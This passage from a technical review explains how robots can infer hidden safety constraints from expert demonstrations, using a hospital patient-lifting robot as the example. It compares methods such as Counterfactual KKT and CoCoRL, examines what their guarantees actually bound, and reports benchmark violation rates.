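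Papadimitriou and colleagues say their method can also learn from fragments of a demonstration, from imperfect demonstrators, and in environments where actions have uncertain results. It outperformed earlier methods in their tests. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have mainly validated it on problems with a limited number of separate states. Versions that use neural networks can handle continuous movement, but they only approximate the posterior.

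A posterior over forbidden states still doesn't show which violations are worst. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) address this in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* by asking a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The person also indicates how large the gaps between the groups should be, because a ranking alone doesn't show how much worse one violation is than another. In one test, the penalty was 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one.

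This method gives the robot information about severity that careful demonstrations lack, but it requires examples of violations. It also produces penalties, so a large enough benefit could still outweigh one.

### Learning from several tasks

Demonstrations of different tasks help to separate forbidden behaviour from behaviour that was simply not useful. Nobody uses the corridor to cross the ward, but a nurse might use it to reach a room on the other side. If nurses take it for that task, no constraint shared by both tasks can forbid it. If they make a long detour to avoid it, the robot has strong evidence that it is forbidden.

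Liu and colleagues describe a method by Kim and others (2023) that treats this as a game between a policy and a constraint. Let J(π, f) be the average total of a quantity f over episodes under policy π, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. The reward is r, the inferred cost is c and λ sets the weight of the cost. Leaving out some technical terms, the game is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)$$

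The policy π is chosen to maximise reward minus weighted cost, J(π, r − λc). The constraint c is chosen to maximise J(π, c) − J($\pi_E$, c), which is large when the policy incurs costs that the expert avoids. With several tasks, each has its own reward, expert and policy, but all share the same c.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this approach. It describes training as producing a constraint under which a policy that maximises the known reward generates the expert's trajectories. The training game compares average costs, so it has the same weakness as an expected-cost limit.

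### Methods based on optimality conditions

Some methods infer a constraint from the demonstration itself, without searching for better trajectories. Suppose a nurse always raises a patient to 0.9 metres, although the nominal reward, −(h − 1.2)², is highest at a height h of 1.2 metres. The slope of the reward at 0.9 metres is 0.6, so raising the patient slightly higher would earn more. An unconstrained nurse would continue to 1.2 metres, where the slope is zero, so stopping at 0.9 metres suggests a limit there.

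The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* express this balance mathematically. If c(x) ≤ 0 means that x is allowed, then at a constrained optimum

$$\nabla r(x)=\lambda\,\nabla c(x), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,c(x)=0$$

The symbol ∇ means slope, or the list of slopes when x has several parts. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert. In the example, c(h) = h − 0.9, so its slope is 1 and λ is 0.6. When the expert isn't at the limit, λ is zero and the constraint has no effect.

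Some methods look for a constraint that brings the demonstrations as close as possible to satisfying the conditions for local optimality, meaning that no small change would improve them. The expert therefore doesn't have to find the best trajectory overall. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) uses this approach to estimate unknown parts of the cost and the constraint together. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, infers constraints with straight edges this way.

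Such methods can learn a lot from a few demonstrations, but they typically need known equations for how the robot moves and a general form for the constraint, such as a sphere of unknown size.

### Counterfactual KKT

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) aims to remove both requirements. Its method, Counterfactual KKT, learns the robot's dynamics from the demonstrations and represents the constraint with a neural network. It doesn't need examples of unsafe behaviour.

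The network learns partly from the demonstrations. Its training objective penalises it for marking the expert's states as forbidden and for departing from the KKT conditions. A further term discourages it from treating every demonstrated state as far from the limit. The researchers apply the KKT conditions to each step separately, although the full conditions link each step to its neighbours. When they tried the full conditions, training failed on two tasks and produced very low rewards on the others.

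Demonstrations contain no violations, so Zhang and colleagues generate likely ones with the learned dynamics:

1. The method takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and makes 64 copies of its actions with random changes.
2. It predicts where each altered sequence would lead, and does the same for the expert's original actions.
3. It adds up the rewards and includes an estimate of how much reward could follow the last step. Without that estimate, a sequence that gained a little now but left the robot about to fall could look good.
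4. If an altered sequence scores better than the original, the method assumes that it breaks a hidden rule and trains the network to give its states higher constraint values.

These synthetic trajectories play the same role as the better-scoring trajectories in Chou and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues proved that each one must contain a violation if the expert is perfect and the predictions of movement and future reward are exact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the selected trajectories against the true constraints. In each of five simulated tasks, at least 92% contained a violation. Violations sometimes took several steps to develop. In the HalfCheetah task, no selected trajectory was in a forbidden state after the first step, but 83% were by the last.

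The researchers compared Counterfactual KKT with earlier *offline* methods, which learn from stored data without further trial and error. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the true and inferred maps by dividing the area both marked as forbidden by the area either marked. The overlap averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT, 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main offline alternative, and 0.38 for SMODICE, an adapted imitation method. They treated the 15% of locations with the highest scores as forbidden for every method, so the comparison shows how well each method ranked locations, but not whether it would have chosen the right cut-off by itself.

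They then used the inferred constraints to train policies for the five robot tasks. The table shows the average number of steps in violation during a 1,000-step episode:

| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Distance backwards | 83.0 | 54.3 |
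| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT reduced violations on every task, by 35% to 97%, even though ICSDICE had 200,000 additional steps of imperfect behaviour to learn the constraint from. Both methods then used that imperfect data to train the policies, with Counterfactual KKT filtering out steps that its learned constraint classified as unsafe. The "without unsafe data" in the title therefore applies only to learning the constraint.

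The inferred constraints were also less accurate than one might expect from the drop in violations. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the network gave a forbidden state a higher score than an allowed one. It did so 99% of the time for HalfCheetah, but only 62% for the Ant's joint-speed limit and 60% for Hopper, compared with 50% for guessing.

Further tests showed why the method needs both sources of training. The network rejected every step in the imperfect data when trained only on the synthetic trajectories, and it allowed too many steps on four of the five tasks when trained only on the KKT conditions. The combined version came closest to the correct share of allowed steps, though it was somewhat too strict on every task.

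### What the methods must be given

| Method | Reward | How the world responds | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Known cost | Known equations | Safe and close to optimal |
| Scobee and Sastry | Known, or learned before the constraint applied | Known model with predictable outcomes | No violations |
| Anwar and colleagues | Known | Simulator | No violations |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Known | Known model | Can be imperfect or incomplete |
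| Papadimitriou and Brown | Known, apart from penalties | Not needed to infer the constraint | Sorted by quality, including violations |
| Kim and others | Known for each task | A way to train policies, such as a simulator | Experts performing several tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Known, with known slopes | Learned from the demonstrations | Safe and close to optimal |

Knowing the reward is the hardest requirement for a hospital to meet, and mistakes in the reward can look like constraints. Suppose nurses avoid the window route only because the afternoon sun makes it uncomfortable. If the nominal reward leaves out comfort, the algorithm will infer that the route is prohibited, and the robot will be too cautious. Missing a real constraint is more dangerous. If the nominal reward wrongly treats a hazardous shortcut as slow, the reward alone will explain why nurses don't use it, and the algorithm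 may not prohibit it.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Average violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per episode on HalfCheetah, and they also rose on the other four tasks. Also training the network to match the slopes of the true reward reduced HalfCheetah violations to 51 steps, but this requires the true reward. Lindner and colleagues avoid that requirement by building a convex safe set directly from the demonstrations.

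## What does an inferred constraint guarantee?

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), has a stronger guarantee than most constraint inference. If every demonstrator was safe, any policy in the set it builds is safe too, even if the demonstrators' goals were different and unknown. How well this protects a patient during a single lift depends on how the theorem defines "safe".

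### A convex set of safe policies

CoCoRL assumes that each hidden constraint is a limit on an expected cost and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose one nurse's lifts average 2 counts of painful grip and 10 of tilting the patient, while another nurse's average 8 and 4. Both nurses are known to comply, but the weights and the limit are unknown. A robot policy that averages 5 counts of grip and 7 of tilt has an expected cost halfway between theirs whatever the weights are, so it must comply too.

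The general argument takes one line:

$$J(\pi)=\phi\cdot f(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi\cdot f(\pi_i)\le \xi$$

Here f(π) is the policy's list of expected feature counts, φ contains the hidden weights and ξ is the hidden limit. The policy's counts are a mixture of the demonstrators' counts, with shares λ that add up to 1. Any policy whose counts are such a mixture satisfies every constraint that all the demonstrators satisfy, even if the demonstrators are poor at the task. The set of these policies is also as large as it can be given the demonstrations, because for any policy outside it, some constraints would fit the demonstrations and forbid that policy.

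The robot then searches this set for the policy with the highest return on its own task. With more demonstrations, the robot's return rises to that of the best safe policy, provided that the demonstrators are close to optimal, have varied enough goals and pursue rewards that are weighted sums of the same features.

An inferred reward can't always replace an inferred constraint. Suppose a ward has two hoists, and each may do at most half the lifts so that its motor can cool. The nurse tosses a coin to choose a hoist for each lift. A reward function that makes this behaviour optimal has to value the two hoists equally, but then it is also optimal to use the left hoist for every lift, which overheats its motor. Lindner and colleagues use an example like this to prove that reward inference can lead to unsafe policies. They also show that one shared penalty may not work for two tasks. If the hoists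 are equally quick in one task and the right one is quicker in another, no single penalty makes the coin toss optimal in both. These examples depend on a limit on average use, since a ban on one hoist wouldn't require the nurse to toss a coin.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection. The demonstrators had different destinations and preferences but shared limits on speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. CoCoRL's policies stayed within these limits, even when the demonstrations included only left and right turns and the car had to drive straight, or when the demonstrations were among defensive drivers and the car faced aggressive ones. With about 200 demonstrations, the policies also earned high returns. When CoCoRL found no policy in the inferred safe set, the car waited at the intersection and earned nothing.

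Cars that learned from inferred rewards usually avoided crashes too, but they ignored the speed limit and the safe distance when these conflicted with the reward. They violated the constraints much more often when the task changed, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size for the new reward.

### What "safe" means in the theorem

In the driving test, a policy counted as safe if it was in a collision for fewer than 5% of steps, off the road for fewer than 10%, speeding for fewer than 20%, and too close to another car for fewer than 20%. A car that spent four steps of every 100-step run in a collision would pass, even though its probability of catastrophe in each run would be 100%.

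The theorem is much more useful if the cost is undiscounted and equals 1 the first time the policy drops a patient and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe in an episode. In that case, a policy in CoCoRL's set is no more likely to drop a patient than the worst demonstrator. Few results in this field bound the risk in a single episode so directly.

But the hospital would have to include falls among the features and know each nurse's fall rate. Lindner and colleagues have a version of the theorem for counts estimated from recordings. It guarantees with high probability that a policy in the estimated set exceeds the true limit by at most a chosen margin. Suppose there are ten nurses and one constraint, and the hospital wants 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point. For a cost of 0 or 1 per lift, Hoeffding's inequality asks for

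$$\frac{\ln(10/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 26{,}500$$

lifts from each nurse. The probability in this guarantee comes from the sampling of the recordings.

A further difficulty arises if the nurses are so careful that no recording contains a fall. Every estimated fall count is then zero, and so is every mixture of them, so the estimated set contains only policies under which no patient ever falls. There may be no such policy on a ward where any patient could have a seizure. Lindner and colleagues' software allows a small tolerance when the demonstrations don't vary in some direction. The permitted fall rate would then depend on that tolerance, and the hospital would still need to measure whether the robot stayed within that rate.

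### The car and the tree

CoCoRL limits totals over an episode. Many other methods label individual states as forbidden, which seems closer to a hard constraint. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) examined which states these methods label as forbidden in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

Suppose an expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit one. But a car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs

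$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{20^2}{2\times 8}=25 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If it is heading for a tree 20 metres away and has no room to steer, it will crash, although it hasn't touched anything yet. This state belongs to the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which nobody can guarantee to avoid the failure set. The tube includes the failure set itself and allows for the worst disturbance in an assumed range, such as a gust or a patch of mud.

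Qadri and colleagues first prove that demonstrations can't show whether a driver's rule is to avoid the tree or to avoid the tube. A driver who is certain to avoid the tree never enters the tube, because from there the worst disturbance would cause a crash. A driver who avoids the tube also avoids the tree, because the tube contains the tree. The two rules therefore permit the same driving, so the best driver under one is also the best under the other.

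They then show that an ideal inference algorithm settles on the tube. The algorithm trains a learner with no constraint and a bonus for varied behaviour, so the learner visits every state with some probability. A classifier compares the learner's visits with the expert's and gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The expert never enters the tube, so the denominator is zero there and the score is infinite. Outside the tube, the proof assumes that the expert visits every state at least occasionally, which keeps the score finite. The states with infinite scores are then exactly the tube.

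Learning the tube would be better for the hospital than learning the failure set. A robot that always stayed outside the true tube would have zero probability of catastrophe, as long as disturbances stayed within the assumed range. A robot that knew only the failure set might not recognise the danger until the patient was already falling.

The assumption about coverage is hard to meet because real experts don't visit every safe state, and the classifier labels the ones they miss as forbidden. Demonstrations of many different tasks help. Qadri and colleagues simulated about 200 routes around a circular obstacle, once with an agile car and once with a sluggish one. The learned sets resembled the tubes they had computed separately, and they attribute the errors to gaps in coverage. The agile car's tube was barely larger than the obstacle, so experiments with agile robots may have given the impression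 that inference recovers the obstacle itself.

### Moving the constraint to a heavier vehicle

A tube depends on the vehicle. A loaded truck that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose its safety monitor uses the constraint learned from the car and checks one state at a time. If the truck were 40 metres from the tree at that speed, the monitor would detect no violation, but the truck could no longer stop in time.

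Qadri and colleagues analyse a different use of the constraint, in which the truck learns a complete policy with its own dynamics. This works much better because the truck can predict that it will enter the forbidden zone unless it brakes early, so its policy is about the same as if it had learned from another truck. They expect the truck to be too cautious when the first vehicle was only moderately agile, but that doesn't follow from their assumptions. If the first vehicle's tube lies inside the truck's, a truck that stays out of its own tube also stays out of the first vehicle's.

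A learned constraint can also be too cautious. A car that learned from trucks would keep 50 metres away from the tree when it needed only 25. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several kinds of vehicle and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid, which should match the area the tree occupies more closely.

The lifting robot has the same problem. A strong nurse may be able to steady a patient who has tilted by 20 degrees, while the robot can do so only up to 10 degrees. Nurses' demonstrations would make 15 degrees look safe, and a monitor based on them would step in too late. CoCoRL is less affected because it limits features such as time in collision, which mean the same thing for every machine.

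### Errors that remain

The demonstrations contain almost no evidence about places where nurses had no reason to go, and different algorithms treat these places in opposite ways. Scobee and Sastry's method leaves the slow corridor open even if it passes a stairwell, while a classifier may forbid such places. In one experiment in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, the expert's routes clustered around an obstacle, and the learned constraint forbade both the obstacle and distant empty space. Too many bans make a robot less useful, but a missing ban causes no trouble until a new task sends the robot past the stairwell.

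Selective removal of demonstrations is harder to detect. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) generated their standard demonstrations by running a trained agent and leaving out every run that broke the constraint. This is suitable for testing whether an algorithm can find a constraint. But in a hospital, if somebody deleted the failures, a nurse who dropped one patient in ten could supply 300 recordings without a drop after about 333 lifts.

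Suppose instead that the hospital keeps every recording, and they show 300 lifts in a row without a drop. By the zero-failure rule, the nurse's own drop rate could still be as high as 1%. The same would be true of a robot that reproduced the nurse's behaviour perfectly, and a less accurate copy could be worse. The sample requirement of one drop in 20 million lifts is 200,000 times stricter than that 1% bound.

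Some recordings may also contain unnoticed violations. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of violations by making their demonstrators take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the hidden rule. As the share rose, the learned policies broke the rule more often and earned less reward. The maximum-entropy method, which extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous movement, performed best, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

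When actions have random results, a safe outcome may be luck. If crossing a wet floor causes a fall 1% of the time, ten recorded crossings have a 90% chance of showing no fall, and an algorithm will probably infer that crossing is allowed. Liu and colleagues studied a milder kind of randomness by adding noise to the movements of simulated robots. The methods generally tolerated noise up to a certain level, and two of them benefited from moderate noise because it led them to infer stricter constraints. Because these small disturbances occur at every step and are easy to observe, the result is little evidence of how the methods would handle a fall that happens in one crossing out of a hundred.

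### How often learned policies break the rules

Liu and colleagues also measured what the hospital most needs to know: the share of episodes in which a learned policy broke the true constraint at least once. If each violation were a catastrophe, this share would be an estimate of the catastrophe probability. In the robot tasks, the hidden rule was a boundary that the robot must not cross. In the driving tasks, which they built from recordings of real highway traffic, the car had to stay below 40 metres a second or at least 20 metres from other cars. Each figure is the share of 100 test runs with a violation:

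| Task | Adversarial | Binary classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was reliable across all the tasks. The adversarial method had the lowest violation rates on the highway, but it earned much less reward there than the variational method. Even if a method has no violations in 100 runs, its true violation rate could still be about 3%. These results are from 2022, and most of the rules were about boundaries and distances, not injuries.

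A more recent test used human demonstrators. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded a person steering simulated robots by keyboard, with 40 demonstrations of each task. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, doesn't try to write down the constraint. It lowers the estimated value of states that look unlike the demonstrated ones, so that the robot prefers actions leading back to familiar states. They measured the average safety cost per episode over 40 test episodes and three training runs:

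| Task | Ordinary learning (SAC) | SafeQIL | Variational method | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 | 34 | 63 | 0 |
| Move in a circle | 392 | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| Press a button | 299 | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Push a box | 245 | 57 | 56 | 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, by 30% to 93%. But on the button and box tasks, its average reward was below zero, and the variational method's was even lower. Neither algorithm was nearly as safe as the human. The mean cost also doesn't show how many episodes went wrong.

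When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, nearly all the methods became less safe or less stable. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy changed between recording sessions, so that similar situations were paired with conflicting actions. If so, recording more nurses and shifts at the hospital might not improve the robot's constraint unless the algorithm can distinguish between styles of lifting.

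The 2025 work on control barrier functions measured collisions directly. A *control barrier function* gives each state a safety value, and a filter changes the robot's proposed action as little as necessary to keep that value from falling below zero. The paper used inferred constraints to label states as safe or unsafe, and then trained a neural network on those labels:

| Task | Collisions with inferred labels | Collisions with true labels |
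|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D robot | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Drone near the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% |

Inferring the constraint barely reduced safety in the two easier tasks. But with the inferred constraint, the drone hit the ground in about one flight in six, compared with one in 67 when the network learned from the true labels. Part of the difference came from a shortcut that saved training time. Without it, the collision rate fell to 9.3%, or about one flight in 11.

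The results also depended heavily on the score above which a state counted as unsafe. The paper recommends trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. To do that, a hospital would have to recognise falls in the validation data, which requires some of the knowledge that inference was supposed to supply.

### Attaching a probability to the constraint

A robot could allow for these errors by tracking its uncertainty about the constraint. Liu and colleagues' variational method does this by giving every state-action pair a probability distribution over how acceptable it is. This made its policies more cautious, but they still violated the constraint in 59% of runs on the swimming task. A distribution over possible constraints describes the robot's uncertainty under a model, which can be wrong.

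*Confidence-aware inference* lets the user choose a confidence level. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe its aim as a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with high probability. Suppose the level is 95% and the method achieves it. If 100 hospitals each trained a robot on their own recordings, about five would get a constraint that was too lax, and a robot in one of those five might break the true rule in every lift. At the other 95, a robot would be safe only in the lifts where it obeyed the learned constraint. Training the policy under an expected-cost limit doesn't ensure that it always will.

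*Uncertainty-aware inference* also accounts for chance in how the world responds. Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that it models this chance separately from uncertainty about the constraint, and learns a distribution of costs instead of only an average. It can therefore respond to rare high-cost episodes, which a limit on expected cost may hide. The resulting constraint is sensitive to risk, but lowering a risk measure does not set a limit on how often patients fall. To get such a limit, someone would have to choose a cost that marks a fall and show that the learned distribution is accurate in its extreme tail, where the demonstrations contain the least data.

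*Gaussian processes* attach a probability to each state. A Gaussian process treats the unknown constraint as a random function that varies smoothly, and uses the data to calculate a mean m and a standard deviation σ at every state. If negative values mean safe, a robot that enters only states with

$$m(s)+1.645\,\sigma(s)\le 0$$

has at least a 95% probability of being right about each one. The calculation assumes that the user has described the smoothness of the constraint correctly. A sudden edge, such as the top of a staircase, can violate that assumption.

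If the robot is 95% confident about each of the 500 states in an episode, the probabilities of error could add up to as much as 25, so the per-state figure gives no useful limit for the whole episode. To be 99% confident that a given route is safe throughout, without assuming anything about how the errors are related, the robot needs an error probability of one in 50,000 at each state, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to about 4.1. Even then, the 99% is the robot's confidence about the rule. If the robot wrongly treats one state on its usual route as safe, it will break the rule in every lift that follows that route.

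*Conformal prediction* needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the constraint, but it needs examples of danger. Suppose a nurse watches recordings of the robot lifting mannequins and marks the moment when each dangerous lift became unsafe. An algorithm has already given every moment a danger score. The hospital collects 99 marked moments from separate lifts and sets an alarm to go off at or above the fifth lowest of their scores.

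If the next dangerous moment comes from the same source as the first 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The alarm misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5%. In general, setting the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores gives

$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}$$

The danger score can be crude without invalidating this result. A poor score only causes more false alarms.

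With 99 examples of dangerous moments, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1%. Guaranteeing one in a million would take 999,999 examples. The guarantee also holds only if future dangers resemble the marked ones, which may stop being true as soon as the alarm changes how the robot moves.

The miss rate applies only to lifts that become dangerous. It helps limit drops only if the robot can still save the patient after the alarm sounds. An alarm trained to recognise the failure set would sound too late, so the nurse has to mark when the lift entered the tube.

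### Two probabilities in one statement

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey ways to prove that a system meets its requirements when engineers have data but no reliable model. When the system itself behaves randomly, verification means calculating or bounding the probability that it meets the requirement. Many of the methods also rely on a random sample of data, and their conclusions then hold only with a certain confidence. A complete statement about the lifting robot would therefore contain one probability inside another:

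$$P_{\text{data}}\big(p_{\text{cat}}(\pi)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\beta$$

The inner probability, limited by ε, is taken over lifts, and the outer one, limited by β, is taken over the datasets that the hospital could have collected. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the hospital can be 95% confident that at most one lift in 1,000 ends in a drop. If its data happened to be misleading, which has a probability of up to 5%, the guarantee doesn't limit the chance of a drop. Averaged over possible datasets and lifts, the chance of a drop in one lift could therefore be as high as about 5.1%.

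Confidence is much easier to improve than the failure rate. Under the zero-failure rule, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many lifts, while reducing ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. A guarantee can therefore have very high confidence and still allow a failure rate that no hospital would accept.

CoCoRL's theorem for recorded demonstrations holds with a given probability over the recordings, but it bounds only the expected cost. Confidence-aware inference gives a probability that the inferred constraint is strict enough, but it doesn't limit how often the robot breaks that constraint. Conformal prediction's 5% miss rate is a single average over both possible sets of examples and future dangers. With 99 examples and the threshold at the fifth lowest score, about one hospital in twenty would get an alarm that misses more than 9% of dangerous moments.

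Some of the methods in Samari and colleagues' survey do bound the right quantity. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't increase from one step to the next. For such a function,

$$P(\text{the episode reaches an unsafe state})\le B(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The reason is that each episode that reaches an unsafe state has a B of at least 1 at that point, and the average can't exceed its starting value. If B is 0.001 when the lift begins, at most one lift in 1,000 can end in an unsafe state.

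Engineers can look for such a function without a model, using data on how the robot moves. One approach assumes a limit on how quickly the robot's behaviour can change between neighbouring states, so that each measurement also covers the states around it. Another takes measurements at random, so its guarantee holds only with a certain level of confidence over the random draw. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show whether the robot is safe. Neural barrier functions, including those trained with inferred labels, are easier to build for complex robots but usually come without a proof.

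To check a barrier certificate, the engineers need to know which states are unsafe. They could infer these states from demonstrations, but the bound would then cover only the hazards they inferred. If the inferred set left out the patient's breathing tube, a robot could pull the tube out in every lift and still satisfy the certificate.
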